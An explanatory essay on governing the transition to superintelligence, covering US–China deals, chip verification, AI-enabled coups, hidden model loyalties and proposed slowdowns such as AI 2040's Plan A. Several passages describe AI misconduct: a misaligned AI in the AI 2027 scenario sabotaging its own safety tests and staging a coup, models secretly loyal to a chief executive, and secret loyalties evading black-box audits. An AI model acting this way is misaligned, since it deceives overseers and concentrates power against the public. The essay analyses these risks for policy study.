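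Suppose cheating gains a country 3 units once, and retaliation then costs it 1 unit in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if the country values each year at 75% or more of the year before. If cheating gains 30 units, it must value each year at about 97% or more of the year before. If cheating makes the country dominant, nobody can retaliate, so how much it values later years no longer matters.

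Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If both countries agreed to let their AI double in capability once a year, and one secretly let its AI double every month, the cheater's AI would be 16% more capable than its rival's after a week and nearly seven times as capable after three months. Each side could deliberately stay vulnerable to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so that a cheater would need a larger lead to get away with it. But a country that could build the decisive technology in secret might still get too far ahead to be stopped.

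### AI that enforces the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on international law, proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. Agents that obey every order could make treaties harder to keep because, unlike soldiers or officials, they wouldn't leak evidence of a violation or fear prosecution for taking part. They might also break a treaty without orders if they judged that their government would benefit, and other countries couldn't easily tell whether anyone had told them to.

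*Law-Following AI 3* describes the same problem between two companies that agree to share the profits from AGI. One company's AI could set up a subsidiary agent that earns money and mails it directly to shareholders, so the money never appears in the company's accounts. The essay suggests that both companies use only law-abiding agents, tell those agents that the agreement binds them too, and let a neutral inspector check the agents in confidence. In a dispute, neither company could use AI lawyers that the other didn't have.

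Rivals could also give such systems the power to enforce a deal. Forethought suggests AI that automatically retaliates in proportion to a breach, or that damages its own country's assets if its government breaks the deal. Rivals could also jointly build a military force run by AI that is loyal only to the treaty. If both sides could verify the AI's goals and nobody could change them later, this force might be safer than a human one, which would be a tempting target for bribery or a coup.

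The treaty in *AI 2027* that helps the vice president win the election relies on such a system. American and Chinese AI jointly design Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, and both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only that system. If the countries had equal computing power and had each replaced 30% of their chips, one that broke the treaty would have 70% of its own chips on its side, against the other 30% and all of its rival's. If one country had twice as much computing power as the other, it would still have most of the computing power on its side until it had replaced a quarter of its chips, so it would need to start replacing them first.

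The scenario also shows how this could go badly wrong. In one ending, both countries' AI systems are misaligned, and they design Consensus-1 to serve themselves. In the other, only the Chinese system is misaligned, and it secretly betrays its own government. American diplomats warn the Chinese, who test their system, but it passes, possibly because it has sabotaged the tests. In 2030, a bloodless coup that the AI systems have planned for years overthrows the Chinese Communist Party. So a jointly designed enforcer would protect both countries only if each could check the design without relying on an AI that might betray it.

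Patell and Guest see serious technical problems even if both sides have aligned AI. Someone with a model's weights can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a country would have to prove that nobody had changed the model since the last inspection. The model would also have to refuse to build successors that ignored the treaty. A model that refused to design weapons might still invent a material that engineers could use in one. Making the model's goals impossible to change would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in them.

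### Checking without seeing secrets

Inspectors who can read everything in a rival's data centre can also steal its methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses two ways to reduce this danger. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data private even while processing it. A country might use such tools to prove that it trained a model within agreed limits, without handing the model over.

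*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant device to each AI chip to act as a trusted third party. Rivals might not trust each other to make the device, so Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each bloc supply its own processor to check what the chip does. The device would lock if the two processors' results differed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own processor. Each bloc could also build one of two nested protective cases.

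Factories would need constant checks too. If testers examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but a 1% chance if only ten were compromised. Random tests could therefore expose a large secret training programme but would probably miss a small theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

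Secure chips also can't reveal what happens in a data centre that nobody knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says states might spend billions of dollars evading inspections. It therefore recommends making violations vastly more expensive, for example by forcing a forbidden training run to take more than 100 times as long. A small hidden data centre would matter little as long as AI research needed huge amounts of computing power.

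Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the chip devices could take several years to develop, which may be too slow. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies could be used instead. That would be quicker, but both governments would have to trust the auditors with their companies' secrets.

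Rivals may find it harder to trust each other than to build the technology to verify an agreement. In *AI 2027*, engineers think their verification tools would work, but neither government is convinced and neither wants to look weak, so they do nothing. In reality, the US and China are only beginning to talk. Before a US–China dialogue in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged officials to discuss the loss of control over AI but warned against expecting a treaty.

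### Smaller and shorter deals

A more modest deal could be much easier to enforce. Suppose the countries agreed to pool only a tenth of future resources and split that tenth equally. The winner would have 9,500 units and the loser 500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each country would value its prospects as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units or so, compared with 100 without a deal. The winner would also have little to gain from cheating. If failure would leave it with 1 unit, it should break the deal only if its chance of success is above 99.4%, compared with 92% for an equal split of everything. Enforcers would therefore need only about a 0.6% chance of stopping it.

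A deal could also expire. It might cover only the resources countries expect to use within 20 years, with new talks before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But if, by the time of the new talks, one side had a 99% chance of winning, it could demand at least 91% of everything. Both sides might expect this and race to be stronger by then, and the first agreement could collapse early. An expiring deal therefore works best if neither side expects to be far ahead when it ends.

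### Deals between individuals

Individuals could also share the risks of an uncertain future. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each have an even chance of getting 100 units if the world becomes very rich and 10 if it doesn't. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values his gamble only as much as a guaranteed 32 units or so. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the world becomes rich, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 to 66 and makes Bob's prospects worth about 35.5 guaranteed units to him.

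People could make similar deals about moral questions. Someone who would value resources much more if objective moral truths existed could arrange to receive money if a trusted future AI concludes that such truths exist, and to pay if it concludes that they don't.

Courts can enforce such deals if both people set aside money they already have. But most common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If governments gave every citizen a share of the stars, and those shares became most of the world's wealth, deals backed by today's savings would hardly matter.

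### Would early deals bind people too soon?

The main objection is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood what they were giving up. Most societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts for this reason. Adults make such mistakes too. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. After AGI, people who made a similar mistake might have no way to earn the money back.

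A treaty between great powers raises the same worry on a larger scale, because a few officials would decide for billions of people, including many not yet born. An equal split could also guarantee an oppressive government half of all resources for as long as the treaty lasted.

Forethought replies that waiting is also risky, because such deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. If the countries waited until they were wiser, one of them might already have won, and its leaders could impose their own unexamined values on everyone. Regretting a deal also doesn't prove it was a mistake. People who insure a house that never burns down would have been richer without the policy, but they were still sensible to buy it.

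This is a good reply to the claim that all early deals are unwise, but it doesn't justify any particular treaty. Forethought therefore suggests several safeguards. People might have to show they understand a deal before they sign it, and the law might stop them from staking more than a tenth of their future resources. Deals could divide ownership of resources without fixing how anyone uses them, so later generations could still decide what to do with their share. A court or a future AI could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known when they made it.

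The power to cancel is risky in a treaty between states, because the winner would have every reason to claim that the original terms were a mistake. The judge would have to be independent of both sides and strong enough to make the winner accept its ruling, which is as hard as enforcing the treaty itself. Limiting the size of the deal is simpler. Pooling only a tenth of future resources would reduce the harm from a badly written treaty, but it would leave the winner with 95% of everything.

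## What stops one company or government leader from taking control?

Even if a treaty kept the United States and China exactly level, one person might still take control of superintelligence inside either country. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many helpers, who could refuse. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders that an army of obedient machines would have carried out. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

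### Why leaders need helpers

Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination problem, because every officer wants to be on the winning side. Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 9 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying out. She joins only if she thinks the coup has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If a few colleagues publicly refuse and her estimate falls from 95% to 85%, she stays out too, which makes the next officer more doubtful.

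Autocrats guard against coups by setting up rival forces to watch one another. Democracies do less of this, according to the forum essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*. They rely more on a legitimate government that everyone expects everyone else to support, on the many offices that can block a decision, and on professional norms. All three safeguards depend on whoever seizes power needing many people to cooperate.

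Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that even after taking power, dictators need police officers, censors and bureaucrats, any of whom might steal, leak or plot. The most capable generals are also the most dangerous, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that dictators could use AI to escape this problem, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. The title suggests that Gunitsky doubts this will go smoothly. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would still depend on the engineers who maintained it, though he would need far fewer engineers than officials.

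How much protection people lose depends on whom the machines obey. Suppose a leader needs 60% of a country's military strength to seize power, and machines gradually replace soldiers.

| Automated share of military strength | Share of the remaining human forces needed if machines obey the leader | Share needed if machines refuse to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 33% | 100% |
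| 60% | None | A coup can't succeed |

If the machines obey the leader, automating the army reduces the human support he needs for a coup, slowly at first and then quickly. Automating the first fifth of the army lowers that support by 10 percentage points, and automating the third fifth lowers it by 33. A country could therefore automate much of its army without noticing much danger. If the machines refuse unlawful orders, automation makes a coup harder.

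### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought give three main risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most advanced systems.

Hadshar describes the first two in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A head of state might insist that AI systems in the government and the army obey him personally instead of the constitution. If he later cancelled an election, the systems would keep working for him, and many of the officials who might have objected would have lost their jobs to AI. A legislature could at least notice this loyalty and object beforehand if it were open.

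Hidden loyalty gives no such warning. In Hadshar's example, the chief executive of an AI company has its systems make their successors secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty to the next. If the company sells those systems to the government, he gains influence over offices he has no right to command. He might never need an open coup, because the systems could ignore some orders and follow others. This danger is greatest when one company is so far ahead that the government has no other supplier.

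Exclusive access matters even if the AI has no special loyalty to anyone, because a small group could use the AI before anyone else had a comparable defence. According to Forethought, a recent executive order already gives parts of the US government up to 30 days with new frontier models before other trusted partners get them. Officials have good reasons to want this, such as fixing security holes. A 30-day lead makes the government's model only about 6% more capable than everyone else's if AI capability doubles every year, but twice as capable if it doubles every month.

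### How likely is extreme concentration?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay from Forethought's newsletter, the forum writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control the future if superintelligence arrives this century and engineers solve alignment. If those two conditions had an 80% and a 50% chance, the overall chance that both are met and such a group gains control would be about 9%.

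Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus considers these less likely mainly because the company's government would probably notice the threat and could use its powers against the company.

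These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Splitting the problem into routes makes it harder to overlook one, but it doesn't provide evidence of how likely each is, and there are no past superintelligences to check the estimates against. The ranking is more useful than the total because readers can examine the reason for it. Governments have police, armies and courts, while companies have to acquire or borrow something similar. That reason is weaker if takeoff is too fast for the government to notice in time that a company is becoming dangerous.

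### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also worries about a less dramatic scenario, in which elections continue but party insiders rely on biased AI from large technology companies to help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, and most are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

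Hadshar expects seizures of power, growing wealth inequality, and a declining ability to understand events to reinforce one another. Like Rudolf, she thinks AI will make it much easier to turn money into work, and therefore into power. People who understood where this was leading might unite against it, but technology may change too fast for them to follow, and those who benefit may deliberately confuse them. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, highlights her doubt that checks which evolved over centuries to work at human speed will carry over to AI.

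Much of this resembles the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Hadshar gives more weight to people who want power and use AI to get it. Extreme concentration of power would also be a huge change from today, when no company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar says she would expect only moderate concentration if AI stopped improving now.

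AI could also make voters harder to fool. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes how citizens could use AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's earlier statements, which takes time and expertise today. This would counter the confusion Hadshar fears, provided the agents work for the citizens. If a handful of companies ran all the agents and shared an interest in some policy, every voter might get the same slanted answer.

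The 23% estimate leaves out many outcomes she describes. If 300 executives and officials ran the world while elections became a formality, far more than 25 people would hold power, but almost everybody else would have lost it. Measures that only prevent coups wouldn't help much against that outcome, since nobody in her story has to break a law.

### Selling every model a company uses

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, to prevent them from having exclusive access to it. If a company's staff had a system that could find security holes in any computer network, the government and the company's rivals and critics could buy the same system to find and repair those holes.

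Buyers would still need computing power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. It also warns that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture nearly all the profits. A company could obey Cotra's rule and still keep 99% of the labour if it ran a million copies of its best model and sold the rest of the world enough capacity to run ten thousand. A stricter version of the rule would need to regulate prices or reserve computing power for outsiders.

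The rule could also put dangerous models on sale too early. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and Cotra's rule as it stands would forbid that restriction. Lawmakers could let companies sell such a model only to approved buyers, but whoever approved the buyers would decide who could defend themselves. A company might instead avoid using a dangerous model internally until it was safe to sell. That would slow its research, which might be an advantage during a rapid takeoff.

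### Keeping several developers level

If several companies had equally good AI, none could coerce the government, and a president who won over one of them would still face courts and opponents using the other companies' systems. Cotra likes this idea but thinks such a balance would be hard to engineer precisely, and that a tighter race would leave less time for work on alignment and control.

Suppose a leading company needs four months to test whether its new model is safe. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can finish the tests and still be two months ahead. If the rival is one month behind and doesn't stop for tests of its own, it will be three months ahead by the time the company finishes. The company may then skip most of the tests, even though everyone who works there would prefer to run them. Cotra's sales rule could make this worse, because rivals could use the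 leader's model in their own research and catch up faster.

A law that required every company to spend the same four months on testing would ease the conflict, since no company would fall behind the others by being careful. It would have to cover internal use as well as sales, or a company could use the untested model to speed up its research while it delayed the public release. The law wouldn't bind foreign rivals. So the case for keeping companies evenly matched is much stronger in a country that enforces common safety rules than in one that lets each company decide.

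Having several equally powerful companies also does not protect against a government that can compel all of them. A president could require three companies to train the systems they sell to the army to obey him, and competition between them would lower the price but not prevent this.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to adopt internal controls that prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. This would address AI loyal to one leader more directly than the other remedies, and would move a country from the middle column of the coup table to the right-hand one.

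Forethought lists questions that such a law would have to settle, including which laws a system must follow and how it decides whether an action would break one. A narrower rule might only forbid AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order. That would leave the AI fewer legal questions to judge, but the rule would still be hard to apply in a crisis, when both sides usually say they are defending the constitution. Under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the model is already supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but Anthropic can rewrite that document.

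Cotra says both her proposals need a third party to check compliance, and hidden loyalties show how much access that party would need. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested ways of finding such loyalties. Auditors who could only question a model from outside mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of its training data turned up suspicious examples. The study used small models that had been given narrow loyalties, so we can't infer from it how well audits would work on a frontier system. But the results do suggest that an auditor who sees only the finished model can't offer much reassurance. The auditor would need to inspect how the company made each new model.

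Companies and governments can also require several people to approve important actions, such as changing a model's goals or using autonomous weapons inside the country. If each of three officials had an independent 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, all three would approve it 0.8% of the time. If the leader had appointed all three for their loyalty, the chance might be close to 100%. An approval rule therefore works best when different institutions choose the approvers.

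### Giving legislatures and courts the means to watch

Audits of AI companies reveal little about what a government does with the models it buys, because government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data and much of the work is secret. Forethought wants the law to require agencies to log their use of AI and preserve the logs as official records. Automated monitors could report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers could speak to Congress about secret programmes.

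To use those logs, legislators and judges would need the capable AI that Barak wants them to have. Suppose an agency's systems make a million decisions a day, a hundred of which belong to an unlawful scheme. If committee staff read a thousand at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the hundred. AI could read all million, though it would still have to recognise which decisions were part of the scheme. Software agents are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they automatically record their work, while people rarely write down their illegal plans.

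Forethought thinks these laws are achievable in the United States. Congress passes fewer bills every year, but it has to pass one for the armed forces and another for the intelligence agencies. Members can add rules on AI to either. At present, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could cancel it at any time. No rules specifically cover general-purpose AI in the military.

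If these checks slow a democracy's use of AI, an autocracy is more likely to overtake it, which matters for the largest route in nonplus's estimate. Forethought accepts this and prefers safeguards that don't greatly delay adoption. Keeping logs should take very little time, while requiring human approval of every military decision could take so long that commanders would find ways around it. None of these safeguards would restrain the leader of an autocracy, who already controls the legislature and the courts.

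### What is in place in late 2026?

The leading companies have acknowledged the danger. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. No outside body enforces those promises.

A board can restrain a chief executive only if the company's staff go along with it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employees could also use this threat against a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI, but it will no longer work once AI can do their jobs. A chief executive whom the AI obeyed might then keep practical control of the company even after being lawfully dismissed.

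Altman has described three possible AI endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relies on reporting by *The Information*. The first is an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the second is a single project that merges the work of the leading companies. In the third, one developer gains overwhelming power from self-improving AI and destroys everyone else's ability to compete. He reportedly favours the regulator and called the third outcome "terrible", but he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. If rival companies all believe this about themselves, they could bring about a race that none of them wants. The staff also have only Altman's word that OpenAI would stop short of the third endgame if it could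 reach it.

The US government's main response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the commitments are voluntary and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

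On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties.

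A company that missed the December deadline would therefore face bad publicity and an irritated president, but no fine. The president could still pressure the company effectively, since his administration buys a lot of AI and can hurt a company in many other ways. But nonplus's estimate attributes most of the danger to heads of government, and a president could use the same influence to demand auditors who look for unsafe behaviour but don't check whom the models obey.

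Neither the charter nor the accord gives anyone outside the companies and the White House the power to enforce it. If Congress made Cotra's two proposals law, courts could enforce them by ordering companies to open their training records. Such orders would be most reliable if the inspectors answered to Congress or the courts and the president couldn't dismiss them.

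## Would slowing or pooling development help?

A country's laws can restrain its own companies but not its foreign rivals, so a government that fears those rivals may refuse to pass such laws. Countries could avoid this problem by slowing down together, stopping together or merging their projects. The most detailed plan for slowing down is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests.

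### Plan A, step by step

In the AI 2040 scenario, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Chinese leaders have their own fears about unemployment and rogue AI, and because China is behind, a deal that keeps the two countries level suits them. The deal should remove the main reason for rushing, which is that each side expects the other to keep going. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how it begins. Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training stops while engineers install devices that can confirm a data centre is running only existing models. Most other countries soon join, forming a group called the Consortium.

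Training resumes in 2030, but companies must now publish almost all their research. Customers' conversations stay private. With less secrecy inside companies, outsiders could spot a dangerous experiment, and a chief executive would find it much harder to give a model hidden loyalties.

Publication also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up, which should prevent a monopoly. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredients label. Many companies would sell similar products, and everyone could see what went into them.

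The delay makes cheating more dangerous, because the world keeps building data centres and anyone who broke the deal in 2034 could race much faster than in 2029. Plan A's next step is therefore mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China builds its own in Canada. If either country cheats, the other can destroy its computers. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, except that each country deliberately puts its computers where its rival can reach them.

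Controlled growth, in which both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time, should prevent sudden shifts in power. The countries would prefer bigger training runs to cleverer algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. They would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander points out that without a shared limit, an economy growing by 150% a year would be nine times as large after ten years as one that started at the same size and grew by 100% a year.

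In 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the limit on its capabilities stops rising. Billions of copies then work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

By 2040, regulators would trust the systems enough to hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI would control the nuclear missiles, for instance, and refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. Human politicians would still make ordinary policy. This should remove the danger that people break the deal. It would also require more than intent alignment, since the systems would sometimes have to refuse orders from the governments they serve. People would eventually be unable to shut them down.

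### The citizen's dividend

In the scenario, fewer than one in five Americans has a job by the late 2030s. Mass unemployment could turn voters against the deal, so the government charges companies for permits to run computers and robots, and distributes most of the money. According to Hamamoto, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, at 2025 prices. Some things, such as land, become more expensive, so these sums would buy less of them than they would today.

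People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. An American gets about 38 times as much in 2032 and 111 times as much in 2035. The paper says this isn't fair and describes it as a concession to political reality. But the gap could weaken the deal, which needs other countries to help find hidden chips.

The payments depend on extraordinary growth, including about 50% in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such a year. A smaller dividend could still support people comfortably, but any version would leave them relying on a government that no longer needed their work.

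### How much would a slowdown help?

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has compared Plan A with other courses the United States could take from early 2029. The first three columns of figures are his estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column is the third divided by the second, assuming that no great future follows an AI takeover.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future without takeover |
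|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 58% |
| Sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Regulate American companies alone | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| Leading company slows down voluntarily | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |

Most of Plan A's advantage comes from making AI takeover less likely. If it did only that, and left the other odds as they are in a race, the chance of a great future would be 29% instead of 42%. The remaining 13 percentage points come from other improvements from a slower, more open takeoff, including in who holds power. On who holds power, domestic regulation does almost as well as the international deal.

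Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. He and four of his co-authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, compared with 25–50% for a race.

### A halt or a single project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants countries to stop AI development rather than slow it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that could last for decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty would outlaw research that might lead to superintelligence.

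Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. If each H100 performed 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation, but only a week to reach the monitored amount. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful inventions, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian control.

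A single project would end the race among its members by giving them one shared system. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that such a project could become a world government without anyone planning it. If takeoff were fast enough, the project's board would control a system that could disarm every army, and the board could then decide how much power to give back.

Forethought thinks this possibility favours a coalition of democracies over a company or one government, because members could resist a partner that turned authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, a person in any of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much say as an American.

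Forethought prefers a coalition to a global democracy partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. But excluding China would leave the most dangerous rivalry in place. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, which raises the commitment problem again.

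### Could anyone detect a breach in time?

Hidden data centres look like the easier problem for Plan A. In the scenario, inspectors can't trace about 1% of the computing power that companies have sold. Satellite images later reveal half of that, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Plan A describes a hypothetical secret project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million. Alexander says that if China hid 1.5% of its own chips, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

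That estimate depends on how much the project could learn from everyone else's published research. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team remains substantially uncertain about secret projects and that members had different intuitions.

A country could also cheat in the data centres it had declared, where it would have far more chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, governments could learn within a few years to verify what happens in data centres. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of each new data centre. But the devices would have to work against a government with millions of expert AIs looking for ways to fool them.

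The halt requires inspectors to find much smaller groups of chips, but gives them more time because anyone cheating with so few chips would be far from superintelligence. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every six months, then after five years a permitted training run could achieve what now takes a thousand times as much computing power. If the research ban made progress ten times slower, efficiency would only double in that time. The treaty's limits on training therefore depend heavily on the research ban, which inspectors would struggle to enforce because illegal research is harder to find than illegal chips.

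Partner governments could place their own staff inside a shared project. Outsiders would see much less, and might attack because they could not tell how close the project was to superintelligence.

### What if the arrangement collapses?

Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the yearly risk were constant, the deal would have about an even chance of surviving from 2029 to 2040. A halt with the same yearly risk would have a 14% chance of lasting 30 years.

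Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why a deal that collapses late could be worse than no deal. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
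|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours |

A cheater could also immediately use every published algorithm that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous.

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy the American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. To stop each other from quickly rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The United States might also have already copied its models elsewhere, in which case it would keep its lead in software.

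China would lose ground in computing power as well. Under the plan, it has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both countries also keep their much smaller pre-deal stocks in storage, safe from attack, and the American stock is ten times the size of China's. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth.

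In an invented example, carrying out the threat leaves China with 30% of what it values. If it holds back, it keeps everything unless the American project ends in disaster for China, in which case it loses everything. China should carry out the threat only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 70%. A leader who doubted the danger would let the cheater continue.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI destroy the data centres automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean about a 10% chance of at least one in a decade.

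A simpler option would be to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be slower. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because countries could add chips later but would be reluctant to demolish data centres they had already built. However, software leaks more easily to secret projects, and developers with fewer chips may have to rely on models whose reasoning people can't read.

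A halt also has the advantage of fewer chips, provided that chip factories stop expanding too. A commenter on the forum version of *AI 2040* criticises the shutdown described there for letting the factories grow. Plan A objects to a halt because alignment researchers would have only weak models to study, so a later race might begin with alignment still unsolved.

If a shared project collapsed, its former members could start racing each other. The country hosting the computers would begin with a large advantage, unless the partners had distributed them among their countries beforehand.

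### Who controls the chips?

Plan A divides control between the United States and China. Each government regulates its own companies, but American chips need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running, and Chinese chips need the same from the United States. Either government could therefore shut down much of the other's economy, even if neither had cheated. Fear of retaliation might deter them, as long as both remained equally dependent.

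Adding a third power makes this balance harder to maintain. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within America's reach and others within China's, neither country could destroy them all. The United States would have to trust China to punish a European breach, but China and Europe might instead cheat together.

Under the proposed halt, the coalition, led by the United States and China, would monitor every large group of chips. This would give both governments great power over smaller countries and their own citizens, but no one would have a superintelligence to exploit that power. A single project would concentrate control the most. Forethought notes that a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders couldn't bargain by withholding essential parts.

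### Who decides when to proceed?

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how countries would watch and threaten one another, but not how they would make decisions. Suppose American regulators think a new model is safe and Chinese regulators don't. If both must agree before the ceiling rises, disagreement prolongs the pause, and the more cautious side could use its veto to demand concessions. The pause would last only until one side lost patience if either could proceed alone.

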